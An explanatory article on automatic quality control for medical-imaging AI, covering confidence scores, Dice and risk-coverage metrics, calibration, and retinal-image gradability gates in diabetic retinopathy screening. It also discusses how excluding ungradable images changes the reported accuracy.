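# Automatic quality control for AI in medical imaging: scoring images and model outputs to reject unreliable results

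## What a quality score is and how it is tested

Automatic quality control in medical imaging uses software to judge whether an image is good enough to analyse, and whether an AI model's output on that image is good enough to use. Hospitals and research groups apply such models to X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, retinal photographs and microscope slides. A model normally returns an answer for every image, and a wrong answer has the same format as a right one. Quality control adds a quality score, a number that estimates how reliable the image or output is when nobody yet knows the right answer. A low score is a reason to repeat the scan, correct the output by hand or pass the case to a human reader (deferral).

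A quality score is a prediction, so it can be wrong. It may pass a bad output (a silent failure) or flag a good one (a false alarm). Testing the score means counting these mistakes and deciding how much each one matters, and researchers disagree about how to do both.

### From scanner to report

In cardiac MRI, quality can be scored both before and after software analyses the images. The scanner records a short film of the patient's beating heart in several slices. Software then outlines the heart's chambers in each frame, adds up their volumes, and uses the change in volume to calculate how well the heart pumps. These figures go into the report. *Fully Automated, Quality-Controlled Cardiac Analysis From CMR* describes a version of this process that checks for motion artefacts and slices at the wrong angle before the analysis, then checks the computed figures afterwards.

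Images are checked early because of motion. An irregular heartbeat, a mistimed trigger or a breath can mix frames from different states of the heart. This distorts the heart's apparent movement and makes the pumping figures wrong, but a later check would not easily recognise the problem in a still image.

The developers ran the pipeline on more than 2,000 healthy people without direct oversight by clinicians. A later version, described in *Deep Learning for Classification and Selection of Cine CMR Images*, processes a standard scan in about four minutes and adds a check that selects suitable images. Its developers compare the series of checks to slices of Swiss cheese, because a later check will probably catch a poor image that an earlier one missed. This is true only to the extent that the checks miss different cases, so two checks that both overlook faint breathing artefacts add little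 to each other.

*Quality Sentinel* (2024) calls quality control of the input pre-analysis and quality control of the output post-analysis. A score on the image is available before any model has run, so it can prompt a retake while the patient is still in the room. Detecting that a model has misread a good image requires a score on the output. That score sometimes comes from a second model. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) measures how far different models agree on the outline of a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, which can be done without anyone drawing the correct outline.

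### What the model returns

*ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), separates the tasks by what the model labels. A classification model gives one label to a whole image or lesion, such as benign or malignant. A segmentation model labels every pixel as part of an organ or lesion, or as background. This gives an outline and, over a stack of slices, a volume. A detection model draws a box around each finding.

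Most classifiers end in the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number for each class, with the numbers adding up to 1. A chest X-ray model might return 0.93 for pneumonia and 0.07 for no pneumonia. The simplest confidence score (a quality score for one model output) is the softmax value of the predicted class, here 0.93. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, use it as the baseline that more elaborate scores have to beat.

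For segmentation the usual yardstick is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and a reference standard, typically an expert's outline:

Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) ÷ (area of the model's outline + area of the reference)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If the model and the expert both mark nothing because the patient has no tumour, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Soft Dice Confidence* (Borges, Pacheco and Silva, 2024) sets the score to 0 in that case, so a model that correctly finds no tumour gets the lowest possible score. Setting it to 1 would give the same output a perfect score. On a test set with many healthy patients, this choice alone can change the results a good deal.

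A segmentation model also produces a softmax confidence value for every pixel, which means millions of values for a 3D scan. Borges and co-authors argue against rejecting only the doubtful pixels, because a specialist given a partial outline still has to go through the whole image. Accepting or rejecting whole images matches how people work, and the share of images accepted then directly measures the effort saved. This requires combining the pixel values into one number per image, and the methods for doing so vary greatly in how well they work.

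### The accept-or-reject rule and the meaning of failure

Once each case has a single score, the system accepts the output if its score is at or above a threshold *t* and rejects it otherwise. Choosing *t* is the hard part, and the choice depends on how many errors a clinic will tolerate and how many cases its staff can review.

To test whether the rule works, researchers need a test set with a reference standard and a definition of failure. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) defines failure with a risk function, which gives each output a number that rises as the output gets worse. The risk could also be an expert's label of high, medium or low. The paper's comparison of methods uses 1 minus the Dice score, so an outline with a Dice score of 0.9 has a risk of 0.1. For a classifier, the risk is usually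 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Many segmentation studies count an outline as a failure if its Dice score is below a cut-off. The cut-off is 0.50 in *Cross-Model Agreement* and 0.7 in *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of anatomical segmentation in CT and MRI. Zenk and colleagues accept this approach where the application has a natural limit. Often it has none, for instance when nobody has measured how much two experts differ on the same scans. A cut-off of 0.50 then has no clinical meaning, yet it fails an outline that scores 0.49, passes one that scores 0.51, and treats scores of 0.51 and 0.95 as equally good.

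Technical failures and harmful errors also do not always coincide. Suppose a model outlines a 1,500 ml liver but leaves out 75 ml at the edge, giving a Dice score of 0.974. In another patient, it outlines a 100 ml tumour perfectly but misses a second tumour of 1 ml, giving a Dice score of 0.995. The second output is much better by the usual risk function, although the liver outline may well be fit for use and the missed tumour could be a metastasis that changes the treatment.

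Measured data show the same divergence. Kataria, Sabin and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models*, studied PET scans, which show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Doctors use the total volume of active tumour to estimate a patient's prognosis. Across 489 patients with tumours, the Dice score of a leading model followed the error in that volume fairly closely, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Yet with illustrative limits of 0.80 for the Dice score and 25% for the volume error, the segmentations of 82 patients met one limit and failed the other. Half had a good Dice score and a bad volume, and half the reverse. The Dice score falls as the sum of wrongly included and wrongly omitted tissue rises, whereas the volume error is the difference between the two, so opposite mistakes cancel in the volume error.

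Missed lesions barely affect either number. The model missed 54.9% of lesions under 15 mm across and 8.8% of those over 30 mm, but the median error from entirely missed lesions was only 0.3% of a patient's tumour volume. Some of the small lesions it missed may be stray fragments in the reference outlines. Kataria and colleagues also note that these scans were used in an earlier stage of the model's training, so it may do worse on new patients. They recommend that studies report the number of missed lesions alongside the Dice score.

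Where the missing tissue lies makes no difference to the Dice score either. *Whole-Slice Misses Escape Round-Trip Filtering and Volumetric Dice* (2026) gives the formula for a model that omits a fraction *f* of an organ and adds nothing false:

Dice = 2(1 − *f*) ÷ (2 − *f*)

If a model misses a tenth of the organ, the Dice score is 0.947, whether the model trims every slice a little or misses a tenth of the slices altogether. The second pattern is common. In 120 patients from a dataset new to the model, 71.8% of the missed spleen volume was on slices where the model had missed the organ. A pixel-level test can hide as much as a volume test. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives an example of a model that finds nearly all diseased pixels but misses whole lesions, which can happen because the large lesions contain most of the pixels.

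Every measure in the rest of this section takes the risk function as given. If that function assigns a missed metastasis a risk of 0.005, a quality score that ranks the case among the safest in the test set is counted as correct.

### Coverage, selective risk and the areas under two curves

Take *N* test cases, each with a risk and a score. At a threshold *t*,

coverage = (number of cases with a score of at least *t*) ÷ *N*

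selective risk = (sum of the risks of those cases) ÷ (number of those cases)

Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and selective risk is the average error among them. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the score is any good, raises selective risk too. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it, AURC, sums the curve up in one number, where lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes it as a plain average:

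AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) ÷ *N*

Here *R*₁ is the risk of the case with the highest confidence, *R*₂ is the average risk of the top two, and so on until the whole test set is included. If the scores are random, AURC on average equals the average risk of all cases, which makes this average the natural baseline.

Failure AUROC needs a yes-or-no definition of failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure:

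failure AUROC = (pairs in which the correct output scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one correct output and one failure)

Failure AUROC compares the scores of right and wrong outputs, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups completely, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance. The more familiar AUROC of a diagnostic model compares patients with and without a disease, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

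A failure AUROC also depends on which cases are included. *IMPACT-Seg* reports failure AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for a score based on disagreement between models. The calculation excludes every structure that the model failed to mark at all, because a structure with no predicted pixels has no uncertainty to measure. These excluded failures, 75 for one of the study's two networks and 88 for the other, are arguably its worst errors.

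Zenk and colleagues use four cases, with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, to show how the measures can give different results. A perfect score ranks the cases in that order, from most to least confident. Suppose the score makes one mistake, swapping either the first two cases or the last two. The table gives the selective risk after accepting one, two, three and all four cases, with the average in the last column.

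| Risks, from highest to lowest confidence | One accepted | Two | Three | Four | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.72 (perfect) | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.505 | 0.335 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.72 (first two swapped) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.505 | 0.435 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.72, 0.7 (last two swapped) | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.440 | 0.505 | 0.336 |

The first swap is serious because, at a strict threshold, the clinic now accepts a poor outline in place of a good one. The second swap exchanges two outlines that are about equally bad. AURC rises by 0.1 after the first swap and by less than 0.002 after the second. Spearman's rank correlation, a common measure of agreement between two orderings, drops from 1 to 0.8 both times because it depends only on rank, and each swap exchanges two neighbours.

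Failure AUROC depends on the Dice score below which a case counts as a failure. With a cut-off of 0.50, the first two cases are correct, the last two are failures, and failure AUROC stays at 1 after either swap. With a cut-off of 0.70, only the first case is correct, and the first swap lowers failure AUROC to 0.67.

Published AURC values also depend on how the metric is computed. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.284 instead of 0.335 for the perfect ranking above. The gap shrinks proportionally as the number of cases grows and is negligible for a test set of several hundred. Ties remain a problem in larger test sets because many models give a confidence of exactly 1 to many cases. Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier program accepted such cases one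 by one in arbitrary order, which added noise to the result.

### Calibration is a different property from ranking

None of these measures depends on whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. That is the subject of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the cases into *M* bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

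ECE = sum over all bins of (cases in the bin ÷ *N*) × |share correct − average confidence|

If a bin holds cases with an average confidence of 0.9 and the model is right in 70% of them, that bin has a gap of 0.2. ECE is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

Bernhardt and colleagues built a toy example to show how little calibration has to do with finding errors. Two imaginary models give identical answers to 10,000 cases, and the chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the cases. Model 1's confidence equals that chance. Model 2's confidence is that chance multiplied by 0.1 plus 0.9, so it always falls between 0.9 and 1. Both models are right about half the time, but Model 2's average confidence is about 0.95. The calibration error is 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. The failure AUROC is 0.82 for both, because rescaling the confidence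 values doesn't change their order.

A score can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking cases. If a model is right in 80% of cases and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every one, it has no calibration error, but its failure AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores cannot distinguish doubtful cases from the rest. Calibration and ranking are therefore separate properties that each need their own evidence.

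Whether a clinic needs good calibration as well as good ranking depends on how people use the score. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a rule such as "send the lowest fifth to a radiologist" requires only ranking, since the clinic can set the threshold from past cases whatever scale the score uses. A radiologist who sees "93%" and weighs it against other findings also needs the score to be calibrated. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because rescaling a score changes its values but not the order of the cases.

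### The dispute between AURC and failure AUROC

Bernhardt and colleagues used failure AUROC to compare nine confidence scores because AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the score. Their example is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models trained for the same task. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single model, which lowers its risk-coverage curve even if its scores are no better at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones. A reader may then attribute the improvement to the score rather than the model.

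Jaeger and colleagues point out that many confidence scores require changes to the model, such as a different training objective, and that these changes alter which cases it gets wrong. Each score is therefore tested on a different set of errors. If a training method caused the model to make additional, very obvious errors, the score would flag them easily and failure AUROC would rise, although patients would be worse off. Users want few silent failures, which a system can achieve either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC, which reflects both.

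Zenk and colleagues extend the argument to segmentation and add that AURC, unlike failure AUROC, works with a continuous risk such as 1 minus Dice.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) have since argued that AURC gives too much weight to errors at the very top of the confidence ranking. The group includes the lead author of the 2022 argument for AURC. The four cases above show the effect. The exchanged risks differ by 0.4 in the first swap and 0.02 in the second, a ratio of 20 to 1, but the resulting increases in AURC have a ratio of 60 to 1. The extra factor of three arises because selective risk divides by the number of accepted cases, which is one at the first swap and three at the second.

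Their remedy is to divide by all *N* cases at every threshold. The result, which they call generalized risk, is the share of all incoming cases that end as silent failures, and the area under its curve is AUGRC. In the four-case example the ratio returns to 20 to 1. For right-or-wrong outputs AUGRC also has an exact link to the two quantities in dispute, with *a* for the model's accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½ (1 − *a*)²

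The formula can be used to measure the disagreement. Suppose one system has an accuracy of 0.90 and a failure AUROC of 0.80, and another has an accuracy of 0.80 and a failure AUROC of 0.85. The second has the better failure AUROC, but its AUGRC is 0.044, compared with 0.023 for the first. It therefore lets through almost twice as many silent failures, averaged over all thresholds. A buyer of a complete system who looks only at failure AUROC would wrongly choose the second.

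The choice between AURC and AUGRC also affects which confidence scores come out best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, the top three differed between the two metrics on five of the datasets. On one set of small everyday photographs, a score did better on AURC than a rival with both higher accuracy and better ranking. A few confident errors caused this, and the photographs involved were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

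The extra weight on confident errors is less clearly a fault in medicine than Traub and colleagues suggest. No reasonable threshold will stop a confident error, and if it is a missed cancer, one may want it to count heavily. But if the error comes from a mistake in the reference standard, which in imaging often rests on the opinion of one or two readers, the measure magnifies noise. Reviewing the ten most confident failures by hand would settle the matter for a given dataset better than changing the formula.

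Another compromise is excess AURC, which subtracts from AURC the area that a perfect ranking would achieve. *Better than Average* (2026), a study of uncertainty in segmentation, uses it on the grounds that it does not depend on the model's accuracy, though Traub and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it still depends on accuracy.

Much of the dispute disappears when two scores rate the same set of outputs from the same model. Accuracy is then equal, so any difference in AURC comes from the ranking. Both sides recommend this design where possible. The disagreement matters when a scoring method also changes the model, as an ensemble does. In that case, AURC or AUGRC is more useful to a hospital that will install the model and score together, while a researcher who wants to know whether the scoring method itself has improved needs failure AUROC, with the model's accuracy reported alongside.

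Neither side's measure distinguishes serious errors from minor ones unless the risk function weights them differently. *UtilityBench* (2026), a work on language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while their errors differ in severity. In imaging, one system could accept ten harmless cysts labelled as suspicious while another accepts ten cancers labelled as benign. If every wrong answer is assigned a risk of 1, the two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves.

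Some studies therefore count dangerous errors separately. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses the critical false-negative rate as its main safety measure. This is the share of accepted cases from a critical class that the model assigned to a non-critical one. The paper also warns that an area under a curve can mislead at the threshold in use, since a method that does best at 50 to 70% coverage may do worse than others at 80%. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) uses pathology results to calculate coverage for each diagnosis, which shows whether the system accepts the cancers or sends them for human review.

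## Checking the image before it is analysed

An image-quality gate accepts or rejects an image before a diagnostic model analyses it. Most of the evidence on these gates comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two, because early treatment can prevent blindness. Nurses and assistants in ordinary clinics often take the photographs, and many are too poor to read. A patient whose photograph is rejected may still have the disease, so the rejection only postpones the diagnosis.

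### Training a gate on human grades

Software can measure some defects directly. Brightness changes only gradually between neighbouring pixels in a blurred image, and a badly exposed image has many pixels close to pure black or white. Motion, a wrong field of view and missing anatomy are harder to detect, because the software must recognise what the image ought to show. A retinal photograph can be sharp and evenly lit yet miss the macula, the small central area that provides detailed vision. Developers therefore usually train a classifier on images that people have graded for quality.

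The public health service in the Spanish region of Navarre built an AI system, NaIA-RD, for its diabetic retinopathy screening programme. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's three neural networks. The first identifies which part of the retina each photograph shows and selects one centred on the macula and one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The second decides whether the macula-centred photograph is gradable, and the third checks both photographs for disease. NaIA-RD proposes referral to an ophthalmologist if it finds disease in either photograph or if the macula-centred one is ungradable. A blurred photograph of the optic disc does not trigger a referral by itself.

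To train the second network, the developers labelled more than 17,000 photographs as gradable or ungradable under expert supervision. A gradable photograph had to show at least 80% of the retina and be clear enough to locate small haemorrhages. Labellers could adjust brightness and contrast first, so easily corrected faults did not make a photograph ungradable. The network flagged 86% of the ungradable photographs in a validation set and accepted 96% of the gradable ones. These figures are somewhat inflated because the developers used the same set to choose the network and its threshold.

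The network's results were less consistent on two public collections graded by other people. In one, it flagged every ungradable photograph but also 38% of the gradable ones. In the other, it flagged 87% of the ungradable photographs and 14% of the gradable ones. Part of the difference may come from how each group of graders defined "ungradable". Navarre's 80% rule is one of several definitions. Salongcay, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Integrated Artificial Intelligence Grading Using Handheld Retinal Imaging*, called an image ungradable only if at least half of it was unreadable, while *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* required the whole optic disc to be in view for an image to be gradable.

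People also disagree when they apply the same rule. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), two experienced assessors checked photographs from Danish general practices. They agreed on 89.2% of them, but agreement was easy because most photographs were plainly usable. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.53. A classifier trained on such labels learns from the same inconsistent judgements.

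The standard for calling an image ungradable can also change over time. By NaIA-RD's measure, the share of ungradable cases in Navarre rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. The general practitioners who read the photographs did not refer more patients in the years with more ungradable cases. Instead, they looked for disease in photographs they would earlier have called ungradable. Pinto and colleagues regard this as a sensible adaptation, possibly to the pandemic.

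NaIA-RD also searches ungradable photographs for disease. A single haemorrhage visible in a hazy photograph is reason enough to refer the patient, although finding no haemorrhages is little evidence that there are none. A quality check that stops the analysis of ungradable photographs loses the useful positive findings along with the uninformative negative ones.

The general practitioner sees a single number that combines both scores. The disease threshold is a probability of 0.1, and the developers thought it would look odd to recommend referral at "10%". They therefore stretch each probability *p* around its threshold *t*:

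displayed score = 0.5 × *p* ÷ *t*, if *p* is at or below *t*

displayed score = 0.5 × (1 + (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)), if *p* is above *t*

A disease probability of 0.1 appears as 0.5, and 0.55 appears as 0.75. The system shows the larger of the disease and quality scores. This keeps the order of cases within each score, but the scores are no longer calibrated.

Pinto and colleagues compared 19,828 patients screened before NaIA-RD was introduced in July 2020 with 22,962 screened afterwards. General practitioners referred 13.3% fewer cases, yet the share of screenings that led to a hospital eye examination rose from 3.08% in 2018–2019 to 4.65% in 2022–2023, which suggests that referrals became better targeted. The study can't show how much of the change came from the quality check, because it had no control group and the photographs improved over the same period. The practitioners also found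 no sight-threatening disease that NaIA-RD had missed, but this is weak evidence because they saw its proposal before the photographs and accepted 98% of its recommendations not to refer.

### Quality for a human reader and quality for the model

Human graders judge whether a person could read an image, but a model may succeed or fail on different images than a person would. *Learning image quality assessment by reinforcing task amenable data selection* (2021) proposes scoring "task amenability" instead, meaning how well a particular task succeeds on the image. Saeed, Fu and colleagues developed the idea for prostate ultrasound images in *Adaptable image quality assessment using meta-reinforcement learning of task amenability* (2021).

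Two networks learn together. A task network does the clinical job, such as outlining the prostate, while a controller gives each image *x* a quality score *h*(*x*) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the controller to make this quantity as small as possible on a validation set:

average of [task network's error on *x* × *h*(*x*)], with the average of *h*(*x*) at least *c*

Suppose the task network's errors on two images are 0.1 and 0.6, and the average score must be at least *c* = 0.5. If the controller scores the first image 1 and the second 0, the average of score times error is 0.05. Swapping the scores raises it to 0.30. Training minimises this average, so the controller learns to give low scores to images on which the task network does badly. Without the minimum *c*, it could reduce the average to zero by scoring every image 0.

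This method does not require image quality grades, but it does require correct answers for the task, which are expensive when they come from experts. Saeed and colleagues showed that a controller trained on non-experts' answers could adapt to experts' answers using only a small set of them. The score is specific to the task, so an ultrasound image may be suitable for one use and not another.

*Image quality assessment by overlapping task-specific and task-agnostic measures* (Saeed, Yan et al., 2022) compared the two notions of quality on prostate MRI scans from 850 patients. The task was to outline tumours, which is hard, and the average Dice score was 0.354 before any images were rejected. The general quality score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs noise and rare artefacts badly, so a large reconstruction error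 indicates a faulty scan. Rejecting the worst 10% of images by this score raised the Dice score only to 0.367, a gain smaller than the reported spread of ±0.017. Rejecting 10% by the task-based score raised it to 0.415.

Rejection alone cannot explain a gain that large. Even if every rejected image had a Dice score of 0, the average of the other 90% would rise only to 0.354 ÷ 0.9 = 0.393. The rest of the gain may be partly chance, since this result has a spread of ±0.020. It may also come from training, in which images that score low for quality count for less, so the segmentation model differs from the baseline. A hospital would still benefit, but the gain overstates how well the quality score identifies bad images.

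The comparison also shows that the two scores can disagree. A motion artefact far from the prostate makes a scan look worse without affecting the tumour outline. The model can also fail on a clean scan because the tumour is tiny or barely differs in brightness from the surrounding tissue. Rescanning that patient would not help, so Saeed and colleagues suggest a second reader or a biopsy instead. A new scan makes most sense for images that score badly on both measures, and a weighted combination of the two helped to find them.

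Models can also make errors on clear eye photographs. Salongcay and colleagues reviewed 39 confirmed false alarms from screening software and attributed 18 to image quality. The other 21 probably came from features such as yellow deposits, reflections near the macula or an old scar. No image quality check would stop these errors. Catching them requires a score on the model's output or, where a clear image is unlike the training data, a check for that mismatch.

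### After a rejection

The simplest response to a rejected photograph is to take another. If the pupil is too small, eye drops can widen it first. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* measured the benefit of drops using a handheld camera in 700 patients at a medical clinic. With drops, the share of patients with at least one eye that either of two physicians found ungradable fell from 31.0% to 11.4%. The share with both eyes ungradable for both physicians fell from 12.0% to 1.1%.

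Drops help little with a dense cataract, a clouding of the lens. In that study, even the reference examination was impossible in 40 eyes, 37 of them because of advanced clouding. In some patients, drops can also trigger a dangerous rise in eye pressure. One compromise is to give drops only after an image is rejected. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* reviewed a primary care programme that did this for 1,052 consecutive patients and then ran the AI again on the new photographs.

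If the second attempt fails or the clinic makes none, it can only refer the patient. At Johns Hopkins Medicine primary care sites in the United States, patients with a "non-diagnostic" AI result were referred to an eye specialist, as were those with a positive result, according to a summary by the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Referral protects patients only if they attend the appointment.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's retinopathy model. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The developers had set a strict image-quality threshold to keep the model accurate, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which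 was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were most frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph was readable.

A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and reports that 31.5% needed referral for retinal disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Because the figure combines these reasons, it doesn't show how many patients were referred because their images failed the quality check. In a review of such systems, *From Validation to Scalable Clinical Deployment*, Aqil, Weiner and Taranikanti (2026) found that clinics often lack a clear procedure for insufficient-quality results, and that the share of usable images limits how many patients can get an answer in the same visit.

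### How many images are ungradable

Published rates of unusable retinal images range from under 3% to over 40%, mainly because the settings differ. The lowest rate comes from the English NHS screening programme in North East London, which gives patients drops and photographs each eye twice. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) used the programme's records to compare eight commercial AI systems. The highest rate comes from Temple University in Philadelphia, where medical assistants took the photographs in primary care and a trained photographer took them in the eye clinics. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, a report on a 2024 conference presentation, mentions photographs of eyelids and curtains.

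*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on inpatients at a German diabetes hospital, using the first autonomous retinopathy system approved in the US. Staff used no pupil-dilating drops and could not retake photographs the software rejected, so the result is close to a worst case for that equipment. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Australian general practices and diabetes clinics.

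| Study | Setting and camera | What the study counted | Share ungradable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rudnicka and colleagues | London screening programme; several approved cameras, drops | 201,438 screening visits | 2.8% by human graders |
| Joseph and colleagues | Australian general practices and diabetes clinics; no drops | Images from 863 participants | 13.4% by AI, 15.6% by human graders |
| Salongcay and colleagues | Philippine community screening; handheld camera, drops | 5,585 eyes | 15.4% by AI, 7.5% by human graders |
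| Krogh and colleagues | Ten Danish general practices; no drops | Images from 183 patients | 0% by AI, 18.6% by human graders |
| Hunfeld and colleagues | German diabetes hospital; two tabletop cameras, no drops | 875 patients | 26.1% by AI |
| MDedge | Philadelphia; nine primary care sites and two eye clinics | Photographs, total not reported | 42.5% in primary care, 14.5% in eye clinics |

The London figure comes from subtraction. No referable disease (disease serious enough to need a specialist) was found at 171,337 visits, 24,479 visits had it, and the remaining 5,622 were ungradable. The German figure leaves out 92 patients, 10.5% of the total, whose retinas staff could not photograph at all. With them included, 36.6% of patients received no AI result.

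The reported rate of ungradable images can also depend on whether a programme counts patients or photographs. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study of 587 people in Dominica, found that 12.2% had at least one ungradable eye and 8.8% had two.

In the Philippines, the AI rejected twice as many eyes as the human readers did. The comparison was uneven because the AI received two photographs of each eye and the readers received five. The AI had also been trained on photographs from tabletop cameras, and Salongcay and colleagues suspect that the handheld camera used in the study explains part of its high rejection rate.

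Practice matters as much as equipment. In the German study, 46.9% of a medical student's images were unanalysable on the first day and none were on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, the rate had risen to 18.8%. High rates of unanalysable images are also avoidable in primary care. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports on a programme in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and only 1.56% required eye drops.

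### Ungradable images that pass the gate

A low rejection rate may mean that the quality check misses bad images. The Danish software was supposed to return a grey result when image quality was insufficient. It never did, although human assessors found 68 of the photographs ungradable. Staff had also learned to check the photographs themselves, but some relied on the software's check instead, and the camera displayed each photograph for only two seconds unless someone reopened it.

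*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports on 686 eyes in India. Human graders found 50 of them ungradable, and the AI recognised 4 of those 50 (8%) as ungradable. It accepted all 21 of the ungradable eyes that had cataracts. A larger Indian study, *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, covered 20,489 eyes that field workers had photographed house to house with a handheld camera. The AI in that study recognised 65% of the ungradable eyes, but human graders could read about 41% of the eyes it rejected.

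The English comparison can be used to estimate the same thing for commercial products on a large scale. Rudnicka and colleagues counted an AI result as positive if the system found disease, declared the images not assessable or failed technically. Any of these would send the patient's photographs to a human grader, while a negative result would end the process without one. The published tables give the share of positive results with and without the visits that human graders had found ungradable, and the difference shows roughly how many of those visits each system flagged. Three of the eight systems illustrate the range.

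| System | Flagged, with referable disease | Flagged, without referable disease | Flagged, ungradable (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | about 37% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | about 96% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | about 83% |

EyeArt flagged nearly all ungradable visits. NEC flagged 83% of them, but it also flagged 69.5% of visits without referable disease, which makes the 83% less impressive. MONA saved human graders the most work, but over two years it returned a negative result for roughly 3,500 visits whose photographs a trained person could not grade. Under the proposed workflow, none of these patients would have reached a human grader. Some of their photographs may have been readable by the software's standard, and most of the patients probably had no serious disease, but nobody can know without examining them.

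Rudnicka and colleagues also tested sending every patient with poor eyesight (6/12 or worse on the chart) to a human grader, an extra safeguard that does not depend on the photograph. With this rule, the systems detected 87% to 99% of referable disease, compared with 83.7% to 98.7% without it. The rule would also catch some patients whose cataracts had spoiled the photograph.

### How exclusions change the reported accuracy

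Suppose 100 patients in a screening programme have the disease. The photographs of 30 are ungradable, and the AI detects the disease in 63 of the other 70. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the test detects, then has three possible values:

- 63 ÷ 70 = 90%, if the study counts only gradable patients
- (63 + 30) ÷ 100 = 93%, if every ungradable patient goes to a specialist who finds the disease
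- 63 ÷ 100 = 63%, if nobody follows up the ungradable patients

The general formula is

programme sensitivity = (1 − *u*) × *s* + *u* × *f*

where *u* is the share of diseased patients whose images are ungradable, *s* is the AI's sensitivity on the rest, and *f* is the share of the ungradable patients who get a proper examination. Here it gives 0.63 + 0.30 × *f*. The usual figure of 90% is correct for the whole programme only if *f* is also 90%. At the primary care sites in Philadelphia, the rate of follow-up appointments was 58%. If that rate applied to the ungradable patients in the example, programme sensitivity would be about 80%.

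The formula also shows why a sensitivity of 93% is a poor measure of the AI's performance. A system that rejected every photograph would reach 100% if all patients saw a specialist, but the programme would gain nothing. Sensitivity should therefore be reported with the rejection rate and the cost of the extra appointments.

The measured agreement between an AI and a clinical examination depends on which patients are included in the denominator. Hunfeld and colleagues compared the AI's severity grade with an eye examination through widened pupils. The two matched exactly in about 293 patients, which was 54.2% of those with analysable photographs but 34.2% of all patients examined.

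In the Danish study, the AI's sensitivity was 73.7% on all photographs (14 of 19 diseased eyes) and 80.0% without the ungradable ones (12 of 15). Excluding those photographs removed two misses and two correct detections. With so few cases, the difference is only weak evidence that a better gate would improve detection.

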